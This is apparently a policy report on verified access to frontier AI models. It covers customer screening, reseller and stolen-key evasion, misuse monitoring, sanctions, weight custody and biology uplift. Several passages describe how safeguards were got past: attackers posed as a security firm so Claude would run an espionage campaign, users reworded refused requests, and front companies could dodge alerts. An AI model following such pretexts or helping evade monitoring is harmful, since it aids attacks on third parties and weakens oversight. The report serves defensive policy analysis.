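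In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) tested how well banks check who their customers are. They formed shell companies, which exist on paper but do no real business, and used them to ask the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked innocent. Across thousands of emails, banks treated risky and innocent companies almost alike, both in how often they offered their services and in how often they properly identified the owners. The amount of money on offer also made little difference. Banks may fall into routines and apply them to everybody, which would explain these results. A reviewer at an AI company could likewise accept a registration number and a certificate from a front company as readily as from a real one.

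Money laundering controls achieve little for their cost. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that complying with the rules costs $200 billion to $400 billion a year, and that authorities intercept between 0.1% and 1.1% of illicit funds. Those percentages leave out any crime that the rules deter. But Nazzari and Reuter's (2025) review of the research, *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, found no evidence that laundering was declining or becoming more difficult or expensive.

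One cause is that banks can profit from the customers they are supposed to turn away. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), which summarises the review, reports that regulators have fined almost every large American and Western European bank for violations, many of which involved the board of directors. The fines have not hurt the banks' share prices. AI companies have a similar conflict of interest, because approved customers pay to use the model.

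The rules have also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Banks often cut ties with whole low-income countries to reduce their risk, and South Sudan has had trouble getting international finance. An AI provider could cause similar harm by turning away applicants from any country whose company register is hard to search.

The rules have helped with investigations. American studies show that banks' reports of suspicious transactions often give the police extra details or corroboration in cases against drug traffickers and people smugglers. Identity checks for AI may likewise be more useful for tracing misuse than for preventing it. Wybitul expects basic ID checks, which cost less than $2 per user, mainly to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. An AI provider can also read what a customer asked the model to do, whereas a bank may see only that a customer moved money.

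### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and 50 of them are malicious. If screening stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones, it admits five malicious applicants and rejects about 5,000 honest ones. Only 45 of the roughly 5,000 people rejected are malicious, which is less than 1%, even though the screening is 18 times as likely to reject a malicious applicant as an honest one.

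The table compares this with a looser and a stricter version. All the rates are invented, because no provider has published real ones.

| Screening | Malicious applicants stopped | Honest applicants rejected | Malicious users admitted | Honest people refused | Malicious share of those refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 60% | 1% | 20 | About 1,000 | 2.9% |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 5 | About 5,000 | 0.9% |
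| Strict | 98% | 20% | 1 | About 20,000 | 0.2% |

Moving from loose to medium screening keeps out 15 more malicious users but refuses another 4,000 or so honest people, roughly 270 for each malicious user stopped. Moving from medium to strict keeps out only four more malicious users and refuses another 15,000 honest people, or about 3,750 for each. This ratio normally rises as screening tightens when a provider rejects its most suspicious applicants first, because the remaining malicious ones are increasingly hard to tell from honest ones.

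Whether the refusals are justified depends on the capability. If a single malicious user could help start an epidemic, 15,000 refusals might be well justified. But even the loose screening would achieve little if the same user could download an equally good open model.

Better evidence can reduce this trade-off. Suppose reviewers spend an hour on each application that the medium screening refused, and approve 80% of the honest applicants and, by mistake, 10% of the malicious ones. About 1,000 honest people would still be refused, as with the loose screening, but only nine or ten malicious users would get in, compared with 20 under the loose screening. The extra review would take one person between two and three years, or a team of 30 about a month.

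The same screening works much better when fewer honest people apply. If only 1,000 people applied, 50 of them malicious, medium screening would still admit five malicious users but would refuse only about 48 honest people, so nearly half of those refused would be malicious. This favours strict checks for a tier that few people need and lighter checks for a tier meant for most defenders.

The arithmetic assumes that everyone applies once. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which is fair to someone who forgot a document. But if a malicious applicant had an independent 10% chance each time, about half of them would get in within seven attempts. The attempts are not independent if the provider recognises the applicant and remembers why it rejected them, which is another reason to check that each applicant is unique.

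### How people get past the checks

A borrowed identity can be harder for a provider to detect than a forged document, because the ID is genuine and its owner may be willing to help. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined an online marketplace for paid tasks and found adverts seeking people to open accounts for someone else or to pose as another person at work. An ID check would correctly identify the person opening the account, but the provider still wouldn't know who will use it.

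A front company can be properly registered and still act for someone else. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses stricter checks by AI chip exporters on their customers. It notes that exporters can automate part of this work, but warns that automated screening with incomplete or outdated data may miss buyers who hide behind complex corporate structures.

An employee of an approved firm might pass every check honestly, then turn to crime a year later or give in to threats. The provider could not have predicted this from any document available at the time of the application. Repeating the checks would show that someone has changed jobs or let a certificate lapse, but probably not that their intentions have changed.

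Resale is the best-documented problem. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to commercial models, including in countries where the developers do not offer it. They found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly disclose their identities ran 15 of the 17. When someone uses a model through one of these services, the provider sees the reseller's account but not who is behind the request.

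Most of the people who wrote those papers worked in places such as China, where some models are unavailable. Zhang and colleagues attribute the demand to high prices, payment barriers and regional restrictions. Refusing honest users can therefore create customers for a black market that malicious users can also use. Buyers don't always get the model they pay for. The researchers tested eight models on each of three services, and in 11 of the 24 cases the service failed a test designed to identify which model was answering.

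The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and that the network replaced each account Anthropic banned. Companies used such networks to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Requiring a different face and identity document for each account would make a network of that size much harder to run, but it would do less to stop someone who needs only one account.

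Cloud platforms put another company between the provider and the user. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that the fraudulent networks spread their requests across outside cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's own service. For its verified tiers, Anthropic requires customers to link their cloud account to an application that it reviews itself, and to prove that they administer the account. This establishes who controls the account, but the provider still relies on the customer to control which employees and programs use it.

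When another company builds a product on the model, the AI provider may never deal with the end user. A company that sells a security tool, for example, should know its customers, but the provider knows only the company. This is why Anthropic approves such products separately.

Finally, somebody might steal an approved user's credentials. Programs often identify themselves to a model with an API key, a long password that works for anyone who has it. The lowest verified tier on Anthropic's own API platform accepts only keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will accept no API keys, and customers will have to use a method that issues short-lived credentials instead. These restrictions limit how long a thief can use stolen credentials, but they do not stop an approved user from deliberately sharing access.

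### What users give up

Verification requires people to hand over sensitive information. Anthropic's partner Persona collects and holds the ID photographs and selfies. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but does not keep its own copies. It promises that it will not train models on them and that it will share them outside this arrangement only when the law requires it. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users nevertheless worried about what would happen to their data.

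A few companies that verify users may end up holding much of this information. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a study of American states that require websites to check visitors' ages. Of the sites that checked, more than 60% used the same company, which often required face photographs, government IDs and the name of the site the person wanted to visit. If several AI providers relied on one company, a single break-in could expose the customers of all of them.

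A record linking a customer's name to their requests may be more sensitive than their passport photo. A security researcher's requests can reveal which unpatched flaws they are studying and in whose software. Someone investigating a government's spyware has good reason to fear that the government will demand the records. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and logging tools such as Clio, an Anthropic system for analyzing how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. Clio can show general patterns of use, but an investigator needs individual records to find out which customer wrote a particular exploit.

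### Proving a qualification without giving a name

Cryptography could let testers prove their qualifications while revealing less about themselves. An exam board could sign a digital certificate that states a tester's name, their qualification and the date the certificate expires. The tester would keep it in a wallet, an app for storing such documents. When a provider asked for evidence, the wallet would send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The provider would learn that a recognised board had certified the tester and that the certificate was still valid, but not the tester's name. *FC-GUARD* (2026) applies this technique to currency exchanges, where customers prove that they meet the legal conditions while hiding their other details.

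*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related tool that proves only that someone is a real person. Porcelli's design shows how this could work on the web. A person's wallet proves to an issuer that they hold a state ID. The issuer then signs a limited number of tokens without seeing what is on them, a technique called a blind signature. The person spends a token at each website they visit. The website can check the signature, but neither it nor the issuer can use the token to work out who the visitor is. The design limits how many tokens each person can rent out, but does not prevent renting.

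Parts of this technology work, but the combination an AI provider would need does not yet exist. The table draws mainly on Porcelli's review of the components.

| Component | What it would offer a provider | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU digital identity wallet | Proof that a government has identified the user | Late in most countries |
| Anonymous tokens (Privacy Pass) | Proof that a trusted issuer approved the user | In use at Apple and Cloudflare, but no issuer confirms that the user is a person |
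| Zero-knowledge proofs from a wallet | Proof of one fact, with the rest hidden | Specifications published; takes under a second on a phone, but switched off in the EU's reference app |
| One lasting pseudonym per person | A way to ban someone without knowing their name | Under discussion; the current wallet design does not support it |

EU law required every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 had done so. A Latvian official said in December that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). Kennedys' *The European Digital Identity Framework* explains that the wallets should eventually hold diplomas and professional qualifications too. That would make them more useful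 for checking skills. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups fear the wallets could make people easier to track. One reason is that websites can recognise the same person if a wallet presents the same signed document to each of them.

Independent projects have also struggled. *SoK* (2026), a survey of identity systems that let users control their own credentials, found that only three of 12 projects were fully operational in February 2026 and five were defunct or inactive. Users in an earlier study found such a system confusing to set up and worried about losing the secret keys that control their credentials.

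Anonymity also conflicts with accountable access, which depends on being able to remove a user and, after serious misuse, find out who they were. A lasting pseudonym would make removal possible, because the provider could ban the pseudonym and the wallet would refuse to create another. Today's wallet design lets users delete a pseudonym and get a new one, so a ban would not last. For investigations, the issuer could keep the user's name and the provider could keep their requests, and a court could order them to connect the two. Blind signatures prevent this by design, so a provider would have to choose a less private credential.

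A rare qualification can also reveal who holds it. If a country has 30 accredited testers of power grids, a user who proves that accreditation is one of 30 people, and a few requests about a particular grid might identify them. Anonymous credentials therefore suit the lower tiers best, where many people hold the same qualification and a mistake does less damage. For now, a tester with a digital ID can't use it to verify their identity with Anthropic.

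## How is misuse found and stopped after access is granted?

Providers find misuse mainly by comparing a user's requests over days or weeks, because the steps of an attack often look harmless on their own. They can then block requests, reduce or withdraw the user's access, and pass the case to other companies or the police. These measures have cut off many offenders, but some had already been active for weeks, and others kept opening new accounts.

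### One suspicious session

Suppose the five-person testing firm has Red Team Access, and a thief takes over one tester's account. The thief asks Mythos to look for weak points in a retailer's website and write an exploit for one. A tester with the retailer's permission might ask for the same thing, so the safeguards allow it. The thief then asks for a program that copies the retailer's customer records to an outside server, and a classifier flags the request.

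The provider can block the flagged request at once, but one flag is weak evidence of misuse, since red teams sometimes imitate data theft. An automated system therefore compares the request with the account's stored record, which shows that the account has attacked six companies in two days from a country where the firm has no staff.

A person then reviews the case. Anthropic's employees cannot normally read stored conversations with its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a flag can give a small group of approved reviewers access to them, and a log that the reviewers cannot change records each time they look.

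The reviewer compares the six targets with the service the firm registered and asks the firm's security contact about the work. If the firm can show permission from all six companies, the reviewer clears the flag. If the firm has never heard of them, the provider cancels the stolen credentials and warns the companies.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a similar sequence for real cases. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who they are. They then ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve the safeguards. Some cases begin with a tip from an outside partner or with public information, rather than a flag.

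### Why providers keep records

A provider that deleted every exchange immediately could still block an obviously harmful request, but it could not link separate requests. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of the same prompt in the hope that one will get through. Hundreds of failures in a row are hard to explain innocently, even though each means little by itself. Espionage and extortion campaigns also consist of many smaller tasks, which attackers can spread across several sessions and accounts.

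Stolen credentials are especially hard to spot from single requests because the thief appears to be the customer. A provider needs a record of the customer's normal use of the model to notice a change.

Anthropic keeps records from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. This limit protects customers' privacy, but if an attacker spreads the work over several months, the records of the early steps could be deleted before the attack is complete.

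### Customers who want nothing stored

Many organisations have asked for zero data retention, under which the provider checks each exchange and then discards it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives several reasons. Some organisations must follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. Letting another company store their data may also mean notifying all their customers and rewriting contracts.

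CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing data would violate privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. That claim is probably too broad, since the regulation allows companies to store personal data if they have a legal basis. But establishing that basis takes work, and a bank may decide that a new model isn't worth it. The more than 100 customers Anthropic consulted also included public-sector bodies. A ministry might also refuse because its prompts could reveal government plans to a foreign company.

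These customers generally accepted that someone should look for misuse, but many wanted it to be one of their own employees who was already trained and cleared to handle the material.

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated system analyses recent traffic there for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. If it finds any, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team then investigates using the customer's records. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot read the conversations.

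*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system reached public beta in late November. It was then available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, but not yet through Microsoft's. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable for their own internal work with no retention. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company can withdraw this temporary exemption, for example after misuse.

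The arrangement should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank, for example, wants to know if a thief has its credentials, an employee is misusing the model, or an AI agent has started breaking into systems without instructions. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to staff the alert queue.

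Alerting the customer works much less well when the customer is the offender, because a front company would receive the alert about its own attack. The ordinary classifiers still check every request, so Anthropic has some visibility into what such a customer does. But no Anthropic employee reviews the longer record, where the most careful attackers would be easiest to recognise.

In August, OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which keeps more of the enforcement with the provider. It also looks for patterns across stored requests without letting OpenAI staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the problem. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act. A customer who disagrees with the decision can appeal and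 choose to share the relevant records.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the preview as a challenge to Anthropic, which had not yet announced its own compromise. OpenAI's version seems better suited to accountable access because OpenAI can remove an offender who ignores alerts. But it may have to decide whether to remove a user without seeing the evidence, so honest users depend on being able to appeal.

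Anthropic's verified security programme keeps records by default. Organisations with a retention exemption can join without having records kept, but only for work on their own systems. The programme therefore keeps records when a firm tests other companies' systems, which is sensible because that work is harder to tell apart from an attack.

### Stolen and shared accounts

Stolen accounts have already played a large part in real attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who found a company's API key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the requests with those of the keys' owners. A stolen key lets an attacker use a model at the key owner's expense, and any investigation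 leads first to that owner.

Anthropic requires members of its verified programme to take precautions against this. The table shows what the main ones do.

| Precaution | Where Anthropic requires it | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Red Team and Specialized Access, and Defense Access from 15 December 2026 | A thief logging in with details that a user typed into a fake website | Theft of an open session from an infected computer |
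| Short-lived credentials | All tiers | Months of use after a single theft | Use before the credential expires, or repeated theft |
| A cap on users | Red Team Access (75) and Specialized Access (25) | Access spreading through a large organisation | Several people sharing one account |
| Devices that the organisation controls | Red Team and Specialized Access | Use from a personal or unknown computer | Misuse by an approved employee |
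| Limits on outgoing connections | Red Team and Specialized Access | Traffic to systems outside the approved list | Harm to systems on that list |

Phishing-resistant login usually relies on a physical security key or a passkey stored on the user's device, which works only with the genuine website. This also makes casual sharing harder, because a tester can send a colleague a password in seconds but has to hand over a physical key.

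A seven-day limit would have cut the time the criminals could use their stolen key to a third or less. But short-lived credentials achieve little if the thief can keep stealing new ones. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered what it claimed was cheap access to Claude and infected its customers' computers with malware that stole their logins. Another such scheme kept collecting new sessions when the victim's old ones stopped working. The victim then has to remove the malware, which is why Specialized Access also requires protection against it.

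Anthropic's system can check compliance with some of these rules, such as those on the number of users and the type of credential. An organisation has to attest that it complies with others, such as those on background checks for staff. A careless firm might attest to this without checking, and Anthropic might find out only after something had gone wrong.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the best-known case of misuse in mid-September 2025. That November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the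 attempts succeeded.

The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences. Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary of the case by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Verification is meant to test such claims. The group would have had to present a real company with a record of this work, though a state has the means to set one up.

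The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations, shared its findings with governments and other companies, and added classifiers to recognise similar attacks. These steps ended the group's use of those accounts but could not recover anything it had already stolen.

### What later cases show

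Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, attackers had widely adopted the methods of the 2025 campaign. One group in Changsha, China, targeted about 50 organisations and had teams of AI agents search for unknown flaws around the clock. Two of the group's members were undergraduates. The hacktivist with the stolen keys worked alone but targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14.

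Some attacks also move too fast for human reviewers to stop, so only automatic blocking can work in time. In one break-in, ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who opened the case the next morning could have helped the victim and prevented further attacks, but would have been too late to stop this one.

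Anthropic found most of the propaganda operations in the report through its own monitoring. It can sometimes catch them before they reach an audience, because people use Claude to plan a campaign before they post anything. It missed at least one until researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner tipped it off. That operation was producing pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic.

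Stored conversations also gave better evidence of some users' identities than their registration details did. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so people working for Iranian state institutions hid their location and registered with foreign phone numbers. They then repeatedly named their employers and roles while talking to Claude.

The report suggests that bans may not keep offenders out permanently. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. Anthropic banned the accounts, but expects the operator to try again and has built detectors for the operator's habits. This is better than blocking a name or phone number, which an offender can change more easily than a way of working.

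Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. That total is hard to interpret because it covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and one offender may hold thousands of accounts. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to analyse. It found that attackers were increasingly using AI for the later and more complex stages of an operation, not just for preparation.

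All these figures cover only offenders Anthropic caught, and it chose the cases in its September report because they were notable. Nobody knows how many offenders it missed. A rise in bans could mean that misuse is growing or that detection is improving.

The cases also provide little evidence about verified users. Nearly all involved Anthropic's less capable models, and the one exception involved someone copying a model's abilities rather than hacking. Anthropic credits the safeguards on Fable and Mythos with greatly reducing the models' ability to do harmful cyber work. That may be right, but Fable had been available for less than three months when the period ended, and few organisations had Mythos. The three-tier programme opened only in October. The report does show that attackers want this access. One criminal broke into an AI company's systems, then attacked about 30 others in four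 days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it.

### Sanctions

A provider can respond to misuse in several ways. The table starts with the mildest.

| Sanction | What gives it force | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a request | It takes effect before the user gets an answer | Routine, but offenders often reword the request |
| Narrowing a tier | The user loses advanced work but keeps ordinary access | Anthropic's rules allow it, but it has published no figures |
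| Suspension | Work stops until the user fixes the problem | Automatic when an organisation exceeds Anthropic's cap on users |
| Ban | The user loses the account and any approval attached to it | 1.45 million Anthropic accounts in six months |
| Sharing the case with other providers | The offender may find other services closed too | Anthropic has shared technical details from many cases |
| Referral to the police | Police can search property and make arrests | Anthropic contacted authorities about the ShinyHunters affiliates |
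| Civil suit | A court can order damages or the seizure of websites | Microsoft sued resellers of stolen access in 2024 |

Blocking a request rarely ends an operation. When Claude refused to name people in the Central African Republic as militants, the user had it attribute the accusations to anonymous sources instead. A Turkish company building an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia responded to refusals by using milder wording and continuing. Repeated refusals are therefore most useful as a reason to review the whole account.

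The main advantage of accountable access as a deterrent is that approved users have more to lose from a ban. An anonymous user can quickly register again, but a testing firm loses access that took weeks to get approved. Its competitors may still have the same tools, and it can't easily fake another year of trading to apply under a new name. A ban does little to deter someone using a stolen account, because it falls on the account's owner. In that case, the provider needs to cancel the credentials and help the owner recover the account.

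Sharing cases matters because offenders often use more than one company's models. Claude could not produce images, so the operator in Bangladesh had it write image prompts that probably went to another company's model. Anthropic mostly shares technical details, such as website addresses and signs that link several accounts. These help another provider look for the same operation without automatically banning a person. A shared list of banned customers would be harder to evade, but one company's mistake could then shut an honest researcher out of every leading model.

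Police can use the provider's records to link a real person to particular attacks, which victims usually can't do. A referral is most useful when the suspect lives in a country that will act on it. Anthropic says it shared information with authorities where appropriate, but the case studies generally end with a ban and new safeguards, so it is unclear how often anyone was charged.

Companies can also sue people who misuse their services. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service and sold access to others. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on, which disrupted the business before Microsoft knew all the members' names. Microsoft later identified four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

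### Models on a customer's own machines

All of this depends on requests passing through the provider's systems or a cloud service that works with it. Some customers want to run a closed model on their own machines, for example because a government requires its data to stay in the country. Once the developer hands over ordinary weights, it cannot recall them, just as it cannot recall an open model.

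In September 2026 the security company OPAQUE published a possible solution, the Weight Custody Manifest. It is an open standard for keeping weights encrypted until the customer's hardware proves that it meets the developer's conditions. The process has four steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and signs a list of the hardware and software it accepts.
2. The customer's server asks a key broker, a service that controls the decryption key, for access. The broker sends back a challenge that works only once.
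3. The server's chips sign a report on the software they are running and attach it to the challenge, so nobody can reuse an old report.
4. The broker checks the report against the developer's list. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only that server can read.

The server must keep renewing its permission. If it doesn't, it has to stop running the model and erase the key. A developer could therefore withdraw access from a customer who broke the rules, even though the encrypted files would still be on the customer's machines.

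The standard alone controls where a model runs, but not what people ask it to do. However, a developer could approve only software that includes a classifier and keeps a log. If the customer changed the software to remove either one, the broker would refuse to release the key. In principle, this would extend accountable access to models that run outside the developer's premises.

There is still little evidence that the standard works. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public demonstration runs as an ordinary program, using synthetic evidence instead of a report from real chips and a placeholder instead of a real key. The demonstration passes 91 tests of the standard's logic, but none shows that the hardware would protect the weights. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers.

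The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, acknowledges these limits. In one test, the broker released the key to approved software and withheld it when the software changed. This showed that the rule worked, but the test loaded no weights and used no protected hardware. Siddique also warns that approved software can still be unsafe, because approval does not remove a function that exports the weights.

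The hardware is the other weak point. Researchers have physically attacked chips of this kind, and the broker cannot distinguish a valid signature made by the chip from one made by someone who has extracted the chip's secret key. This risk may be acceptable for a company protecting its investment in an ordinary commercial model, but it is harder to accept for a model like Mythos, because a customer who extracted the weights once could keep and copy them without further permission.

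### Offenders abroad and liability

Anthropic has traced operations to people in or linked to Russia, China and Iran, whose governments are unlikely to punish work done on their behalf. American police could not arrest the two Changsha students, for example, without China's help. A ban works wherever the offender lives, but it is one of the easiest sanctions to evade. Police and courts are a more realistic threat to criminals who live in, travel to or keep money in countries that cooperate.

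Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in most countries, with or without help from an AI model. It is less clear who should pay when an approved user lends an account to a criminal or ignores an alert about a stolen key. The provider can remove that user for breaking its rules, but this doesn't compensate the victim. Access agreements often leave liability unsettled, as Lavinda found with academic programmes. Anthropic requires a company officer to sign off on services for outside customers, which at least identifies someone responsible.

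A victim who sued the provider would face a harder case, because a criminal chose to carry out the attack. The victim might argue that the provider had ignored clear warnings, and stored records could help prove it. This gives providers an incentive to send all their alerts to the customer, so that they can more easily say they didn't know about an attack. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that excuse.

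The European Commission proposed rules in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm involving AI, but abandoned them in 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, does treat software as a product. It lets individuals, but not companies, claim compensation for harm such as injury or damaged property. A patient injured because of an attack on a hospital might have a claim, while the hospital would have to rely on other laws. The patient would still have to show that the model was defective, which could be difficult if the model had done what an approved user was allowed to ask.

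## Does verified access work for biology?

Verified access works better for general-purpose AI models than for specialised biological ones. OpenAI and Anthropic run their general models on their own servers, so they can give verified scientists more help with biology than other customers get. Universities build many of the specialised models and publish them for anyone to download. An attacker using either kind of model still has to make something in a laboratory, so checks on materials such as synthetic DNA can stop some attackers whom access controls miss.

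### How biology differs from cybersecurity

A model protects people only once defenders have acted on its answers, and in biology that takes a long time. Open-source maintainers took two weeks on average to patch the serious software flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Vaccine developers have to test a design in cells, animals and people, then manufacture the vaccine and get it to millions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) puts the usual time from choosing a drug's target to American approval at 10 to 15 years. Covid-19 vaccines took far less time, but still most of a year. A head start of a few months, which let Project Glasswing's partners repair many flaws, would rarely be long enough to prepare for a new disease.

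Biological harm is also harder to reverse than harm from a cyberattack. A company can restore its files from a backup and fix the vulnerability, though it can't recall stolen data. A contagious virus keeps spreading after the attacker stops. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, argues that biological threats copy themselves and favour the attacker. A poison does not copy itself, so the point applies mainly to infectious diseases.

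A biological attacker needs much more than a model. A hacker's AI agent can find a flaw, write an exploit and use it entirely through software. Someone who wants to cause an epidemic has to get materials and equipment and make difficult procedures work, which gives other people a chance to notice. This physical work also makes the danger harder to measure. AISI could let Kimi K3.1 Pro attack a simulated company and count its successes, but nobody can safely ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so researchers have to use harmless substitutes in their tests.

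The last difference is who builds the tools. A handful of companies make the best models for hacking, but many biological models come from academic groups. These models learn from data such as protein sequences and predict or design molecules. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of the best-performing biological tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open. Only 3% of the 375 tools in one survey had any safeguards.

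General models and specialised biological models are starting to work together. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how, in just under four weeks, a general model made more than 30 open-source biological models run about four times faster on average. Anthropic published the improved code. The biosecurity specialist Jaime Yassif expects specialised tools to become much easier for non-experts to use as they merge with general models. Controls on a general model may therefore also limit what a novice can do with tools that are already public.

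### How much AI helps a novice

Uplift is how much a model improves what people can do, compared with the internet and other existing tools. The best studies measure it by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI.

AI models help novices a great deal with biology tasks they can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four sets that had expert scores, the novices with AI beat the experts. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

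AI assistance also improves written plans. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans written with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those written with the internet alone.

In laboratory work, by contrast, novices who could use AI models were no better at completing the core tasks than novices who could use only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices were randomly divided between these two groups. Both groups attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

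The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. But all of these differences could have been due to chance. A further analysis estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, though the data were also consistent with anything from a fall of a quarter to more than doubling.

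Together, these results suggest that by 2025 AI had removed much of the shortage of knowledge but little of the shortage of practical skill. They are weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Successive models have scored higher on SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several tests, except for some newer models whose safeguards refuse risky questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning abilities they could not find anywhere else, though this is the developer's own assessment. Repeating the laboratory trial with a 2026 model would provide much better evidence, because tests at a computer can't show whether a novice would succeed at laboratory work.

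### General models for verified scientists

At first, Fable 5's classifier passed almost all biology requests to the weaker Opus 5. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut these transfers by about 85% in the company's own tests and made Fable more useful for health questions and teaching. The classifier still transfers requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable is of little use for professional research or drug development.

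A better filter would not solve this completely, because some medical research does involve dangerous pathogens and toxins. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and at first invited selected American organisations, according to R&D World. In that form, the programme was restricted access. Anthropic now says the programme gives life science professionals its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards.

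OpenAI built a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, which it launched for American organisations in April 2026 and opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Early customers included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have their own safety oversight, and limit the model to approved staff on secure systems. OpenAI also verifies that a business is genuine. Government bodies that work on public health or biodefence have a separate route for access.

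OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier is for the most advanced biology and includes a newer model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of organisations can use. Discovery members must pass another review to join the Research tier. Both tiers cover internal work only, so a company can't build GPT-Rosalind into a product for its customers.

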